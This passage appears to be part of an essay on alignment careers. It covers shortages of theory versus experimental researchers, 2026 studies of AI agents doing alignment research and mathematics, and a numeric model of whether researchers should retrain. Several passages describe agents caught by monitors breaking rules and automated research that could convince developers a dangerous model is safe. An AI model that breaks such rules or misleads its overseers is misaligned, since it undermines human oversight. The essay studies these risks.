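The two explanations also influence each other. In 2024 employers told MATS they wanted Iterators, and MATS decided to select more of them. Someone counting the available researchers two years later would find more Iterators, and might conclude that the field does experiments because those are the researchers it has.

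### How to tell the explanations apart

A funder could test whether theory work is limited mainly by a shortage of capable researchers by offering theoretical and experimental posts at the same time, with the same pay and contract length. Independent experts would judge how many applicants for each type of post could do the job. If the theory posts stayed empty for lack of capable applicants, the supply of theorists would be the main limit. If each theory post attracted several capable applicants, the limit would be the number of posts.

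A sudden change in the job market could also help distinguish the two explanations. If technology companies laid off many machine learning engineers while safety funding stayed the same, experimental agendas would grow under the first explanation, whereas under the second, more people would apply for the same number of jobs.

Calls aimed at theorists are a partial version of the first test. The ELK prize, Dovetail's first fellowship and the Alignment Project (which also covered experimental topics) all offered money and drew people with relevant skills. So there seem to be more would-be theorists than theoretical jobs.

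These calls don't show how many academics could do good work for years, since many will accept a grant for work close to their own field without wanting an alignment career. Resolution's founders say that experienced researchers are already in short supply. The evidence therefore points to too few posts for beginners in theory and too few senior researchers. MIRI, which closed its theory team for other reasons, is an exception.

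### Agendas with no employer

Interviews with employers can't measure either shortage in an agenda that nobody hires for. A commenter on the 2024 study pointed out that asking existing organizations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The company will say one, even if the economy could use many new companies. A member of the study team replied that they had deliberately said little about the people needed to found new organizations.

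The gap between hiring demand and the research left to do can be large. Before 2024, a hiring survey could have recorded demand for agent foundations researchers at MIRI. After MIRI closed its agent foundations team, the same survey would have found none there, although the problems were still open.

Asking more employers would not fix this, and the published evidence is less varied than it looks. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that its own evidence comes heavily from a few people and organizations, especially Kidd and MATS. Funders could add a different kind of evidence by publishing anonymous summaries of the proposals they reject. These summaries would show which agendas have people ready to work on them, how experienced those people are and how much money they asked for.

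## Tests of AI agents as researchers, and whether people should move to work that is harder to divide

In late 2025 employers told MATS that they expected AI systems to take over much routine experimental work. During 2026 researchers tested how much research AI agents could already do by giving them alignment problems, open research questions and unsolved mathematics. If agents can soon do most of an experimenter's work, the experimenter may do more good by retraining for work agents can't do yet.

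### Agents that corrected bad behavior in models

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic published in August 2026, describes a test in which agents tried to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each behavior, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a training method, wrote a short description of it, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read each other's results and reuse each other's code, but they weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. Monitors caught a small share of attempts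 breaking the rules, and the team excluded them.

For each benchmark $b$, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$c_b = \frac{s_b - s_b^0}{1 - s_b^0}$$

Here $s_b^0$ is the model's result before training, $s_b$ is its result afterwards, and 1 is a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks:

$$C = (c_1 c_2 \cdots c_k)^{1/k}$$

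Suppose a method raises the result on one benchmark from 60% to 80% and on another from 50% to 55%. It has achieved half of the possible improvement on the first and a tenth on the second. The average of these fractions is 0.30, but their geometric mean is only 0.22, and it would be zero if the second result had not improved. An agent therefore can't get a good score by exploiting a single benchmark.

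The agents found methods that improved the scores for all ten failures. The top methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The trained models also misbehaved less in almost every comparison when another AI system probed them in conversation. But when the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. People therefore have to build several good tests of a failure before agents can correct it reliably.

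Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. The team then carried out these ideas. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

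The contest was unequal, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. The people never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even if the scores of all 150 methods differed only by chance, the best would typically be more than two and a half standard deviations above the average. People proposed about four ideas for each failure, and under the same assumption the best of four would typically be only one standard deviation above the average.

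Another part of the study is more informative about whether agents need human guidance. The team started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and both groups did about equally well. For problems of this kind, with the tests already in place, an experienced person's suggestion about where to begin seems to add little.

The agents did benefit from each other. When the team removed their shared forum, the best score on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1% of the possible improvement. That comparison used only one run with the forum and one without, but it fits Trammell's argument that a research workforce's usefulness is limited by its ability to combine results.

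In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered the same ten failures that Sonnet was trying to correct, so the result is little evidence about other ways the model might be misaligned. Anthropic first announced the research as *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). The paper's later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures, meaning those that already have tests.

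### Agents with an open research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with no score to optimize. These were the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper, partly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, studied the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other looked for a way to detect when a model that works with tables is given an unfamiliar kind of data. For each question, an agent running Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

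The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, with only logistical help. This surprised the study's collaborators. Nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with hypotheses much like the authors' own early ones, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent planned to spend about 40 hours comparing three methods but settled on one after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

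The agents also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later raised, and the agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with a better design. A run on one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

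Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. However, Kirgis and colleagues had good reasons not to rely on anonymous reviewers, whose decisions often depend on luck. When a leading conference had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again.

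A more serious gap is that no person attempted the same questions in six days. The authors had spent months on them, and a new fellow might have done no better than the agents in a week. The study is good evidence that agents could not yet replace an experienced research team, but weaker evidence about how they compare with newcomers, who make up most of the field's recruits.

### Mathematics that a computer can check

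Agents progressed much faster in mathematics during 2026. In February OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems, and *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) noted that such proofs were hard to verify without expert review. By August the company had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, whose arguments came from a model. OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean so that a computer could check them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that each solution had reportedly cost less than $2,000, but that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them.

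In October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of math problems at once, which Zvi Mowshowitz mentions briefly in *AI #190*. If there were 500 solutions and a mathematician needed 20 hours to check each one by hand, checking them all would take about five years of full-time work. The proof checker Lean can remove most of that work, but only for results that somebody has translated into Lean.

Then, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The Lean version of the proof was 17 million lines long. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organizations that maintain Lean and its main library confirmed within a day that both the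 statement and the proof were correct. Anthropic soon used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*.

Alpöge steered the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then went beyond the mathematics he knew well. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes the mathematician James Maynard as "super excited", but he also pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof. David Lorell's computer-checked proof about natural latents had the same drawback on a much smaller scale.

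How much this matters for alignment depends on what the theorem is for. A developer who wants a guarantee about a training method may be satisfied with a proof nobody understands, provided the theorem's assumptions hold for the real system. Lean can't check whether they do. For example, it could confirm a theorem about debates with stable arguments, but not whether the questions that matter for safety have such arguments.

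### Why agents succeeded at some tasks and failed at others

The agents that corrected bad behavior and the agents whose papers were rejected both ran Opus 4.8, so the difference in results must come mostly from the tasks and how the experimenters set them up. Most obviously, a program scored every attempt in Anthropic's test, while the agents with an open question had to judge their own progress.

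Quick attempts may also have helped. A group of agents can try 150 methods in two days if each training run takes 30 minutes, but they can't do that with a research project that lasts six days. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only when a model works for days at a time. But the Riemann hypothesis was one very long problem, and Claude solved it with a checker that could test each step. This suggests that a reliable check matters more than many quick attempts.

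Work that is hard to divide among people isn't necessarily hard to automate. A language model proved the natural latents conjecture after its authors had failed to and a public bounty had produced no proof. Work that is easy to divide can also be hard to automate. Many people can write test scenarios for deception at the same time, but no program can tell whether a scenario measures deception.

An interpretability researcher who retrains to prove theorems could therefore be moving into the work that agents take over next. Agents may take longer to take over the design of alignment evaluations, and the researcher could switch to that without leaving experimental research.

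All these results will quickly become outdated. Newer models have already overtaken Opus 4.8, and Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat their study with several of them. If the next generation of models had better judgment, the pattern would weaken, but the lack of an automatic score also makes judgment harder to train.

### The case for moving now

The argument for moving is that agents will soon do plenty of the work they are good at, so people will contribute more by doing the work agents do badly. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects agents to automate alignment experiments before conceptual work, which includes deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. He counts benchmark design as conceptual work, even though the people who design benchmarks today often run the experiments too. He argues that if experiments become easy to run, specifying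 what they should measure becomes more important. He is writing about the field's priorities rather than individual careers, but his argument gives experimenters a reason to consider moving.

Cost is another reason for people to move away from trying variations that a program can score. In Anthropic's test, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPUs, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour.

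A bad measure also does more harm when experiments are quick and easy to run. Cotton-Barratt warns that optimizing the field's best alignment metrics could produce worse systems than following the field's best guess about how to train them. SAE researchers spent over a year improving reconstruction scores that turned out to be a poor guide to usefulness. A thousand agents could make the same mistake in a week, and their results would look far more impressive.

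John Wentworth gives an example of the kind of thinking he believes agents lack. He had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers and found two figures, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating both experiments would have confirmed both figures. He thought one experiment had actually measured how long the chemical takes to leave the gap between two cells, and that the researchers had mistaken this for the reabsorption time. He suspects that some alignment experiments contain similar mistakes.

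He made this point in the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay by Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic. Wentworth added that he can usually check an AI system's claim that a paper is missing an important idea, but not a claim that nothing is missing. This makes it difficult to train a system to find such gaps, because nobody can reward it for the ones it should have found.

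The advice to build judgment applies even if AI progresses slowly. Arvind Narayanan, one of Kirgis's co-authors, doubts that any single lab breakthrough will suddenly put researchers out of work. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine learning researchers, he still recommended developing skills that complement AI, including judgment and taste.

### The case against

Researchers may not have time to retrain. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours argues that humanity could reach a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, and she wants people outside the field to start working on AI safety immediately. If she is right about the dates, an experimenter who starts two years of studying theory now would finish too late to use it.

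Many people would also be worse at the new work. A good engineer who becomes a mediocre theorist gives up valuable work, and it may take a year or more before either the engineer or a mentor can tell whether the move was a mistake. The few mentors in theory already turn away beginners, and they would have to take on these people as well.

Someone also has to check what the agents produce. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated research could convince developers that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgment is systematically wrong, so training agents to win human approval teaches them to make mistakes that people miss.

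Agents may also make mistakes no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being examined. An experienced evaluator who reads the code might notice this, but a theorist who sees only the final table would not.

Combining results is harder still. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. If all five depend on the same false assumption, the chance could be close to one in ten. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions, and a large number of their results could hide a false one. People who have run such experiments are probably best placed to find it, so some of them have reason to stay close to their present work.

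In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith thinks the field has "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but that there are many ways to fail. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI system as good at alignment research as the top human experts without first making major conceptual advances that no experiment can test. On that view, the most useful thing people can do now is to make automated experimental research trustworthy, then use it on the harder questions. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, has a similar goal. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he considers building such a system much easier than aligning a superhuman one directly.

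Carlsmith and Wentworth disagree mainly about what the field needs before it relies on agents, and less about what agents can do today. Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how people can evaluate it. Relativity would not count, because experiments and mathematics could test Einstein's ideas. He thinks most alignment research can be evaluated as ordinary science is. If so, work to meet the demand for AI systems that are good at science should solve many of the problems of automating alignment research. Wentworth doubts that anyone can verify the most important ideas this way. If he is right, the field needs human theorists before it hands conceptual work to agents, because otherwise nobody would notice when the agents do it badly.

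Theory may not offer much protection from automation. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to start automating AI research within a year or two, as it already has with mathematics. Proofs and well-defined estimation problems are the most exposed to automation. Yet Christiano still leads ARC's theoretical research, which he pursues in case current alignment methods fail. He apparently expects this work to be useful even though he expects agents to become very good at much of it.

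### The choice in numbers

The disagreement becomes clearer with a simple calculation. Let $T_p$ be the number of years until agents take over a person's present work, and $v_p$ the value of a year of that work. Let $T_n$ and $v_n$ be the same quantities for the new work, and $r$ the years of retraining. Then

$$V_{\text{stay}} = T_p\,v_p \qquad\qquad V_{\text{move}} = \max(0,\; T_n - r)\,v_n$$

Moving is worthwhile if the second quantity is larger. The table counts a year of present work as one unit of value and gives the yearly value above which moving is worthwhile. All the dates are invented.

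| Years until agents take over present work | Years until they take over new work | Needed after six months of retraining | Needed after two years of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 units | Moving never pays |
| 2 | 5 | 0.44 units | 0.67 units |
| 8 | 15 | 0.55 units | 0.62 units |
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 units | Moving never pays |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 units | Moving never pays |

In the second row, someone who needs six months to retrain has four and a half useful years in the new work, compared with two in the old. Moving is worthwhile if each year of the new work is worth more than about 44% as much as a year of the old. In the fourth row, agents take over both kinds of work in two years, so the new work must be at least a third more valuable per year to make up for six months of retraining. The last row could describe an evaluation designer who switches to proving theorems.

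These figures assume that the person turns out to be good at the new work. If only one person in four does, and the other three contribute nothing after moving, the threshold in the second row rises from 0.67 to 2.67 units with two years of retraining. The three who fail can't easily go back, because by then agents are doing their old jobs.

The calculation also counts present work as worthless once agents can do it, but an experimenter could then switch to checking the agents. If checking is worth 1.5 units a year and lasts from the end of year two to the end of year five, staying is worth 6.5 units in total instead of two. The threshold then rises to 2.17 units a year for a two-year retraining and 1.44 for a six-month one. So for many experimenters, the decision depends on how valuable they would be as checkers, which no test has measured.

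A deadline changes the result again. If Rodriguez's figure of 18 months is right and nothing after that counts, an experimenter in the second row would have 18 useful months if they stayed in their current work and 12 if they spent six months retraining. The new work would have to be worth at least 1.5 units a year to make up for the lost time. Two years of retraining would be worth nothing, because it would end after the deadline.

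Few people are certain about the dates. In November 2026 Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #193*. This isn't a forecast, because a company selling shares has legal reasons to mention risks that may not happen. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

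Suppose someone thinks the first and third rows of the table are equally likely. Staying is then worth 4.5 units on average. Two years of retraining leaves no useful years in the fast case and 13 in the slow one, an average of 6.5, so moving is better if the new work is worth more than about 0.7 units a year. Long retraining can therefore look attractive even to someone who thinks it has a 50% chance of being useless.

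But a year of work may matter more if powerful AI is close, because fewer years remain to prevent a disaster. If a year of present work is worth ten units in the fast case, staying is worth nine units on average and the threshold doubles to about 1.4. A six-month retraining is less risky because it leaves some useful time in both cases. An experimenter could probably learn to design evaluations and check agents' experiments in about that time, whereas agent foundations takes far longer.

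Researchers can at least get better evidence about their own current work. Kirgis and colleagues' method needs only an unpublished result and someone who knows the problem well. Before publishing their latest project, a researcher could give an agent the question behind it and grade the agent's work. Repeating this with each new model would show how quickly $T_p$ is shrinking, but it would cost a few thousand dollars each time and provide no evidence about $T_n$.
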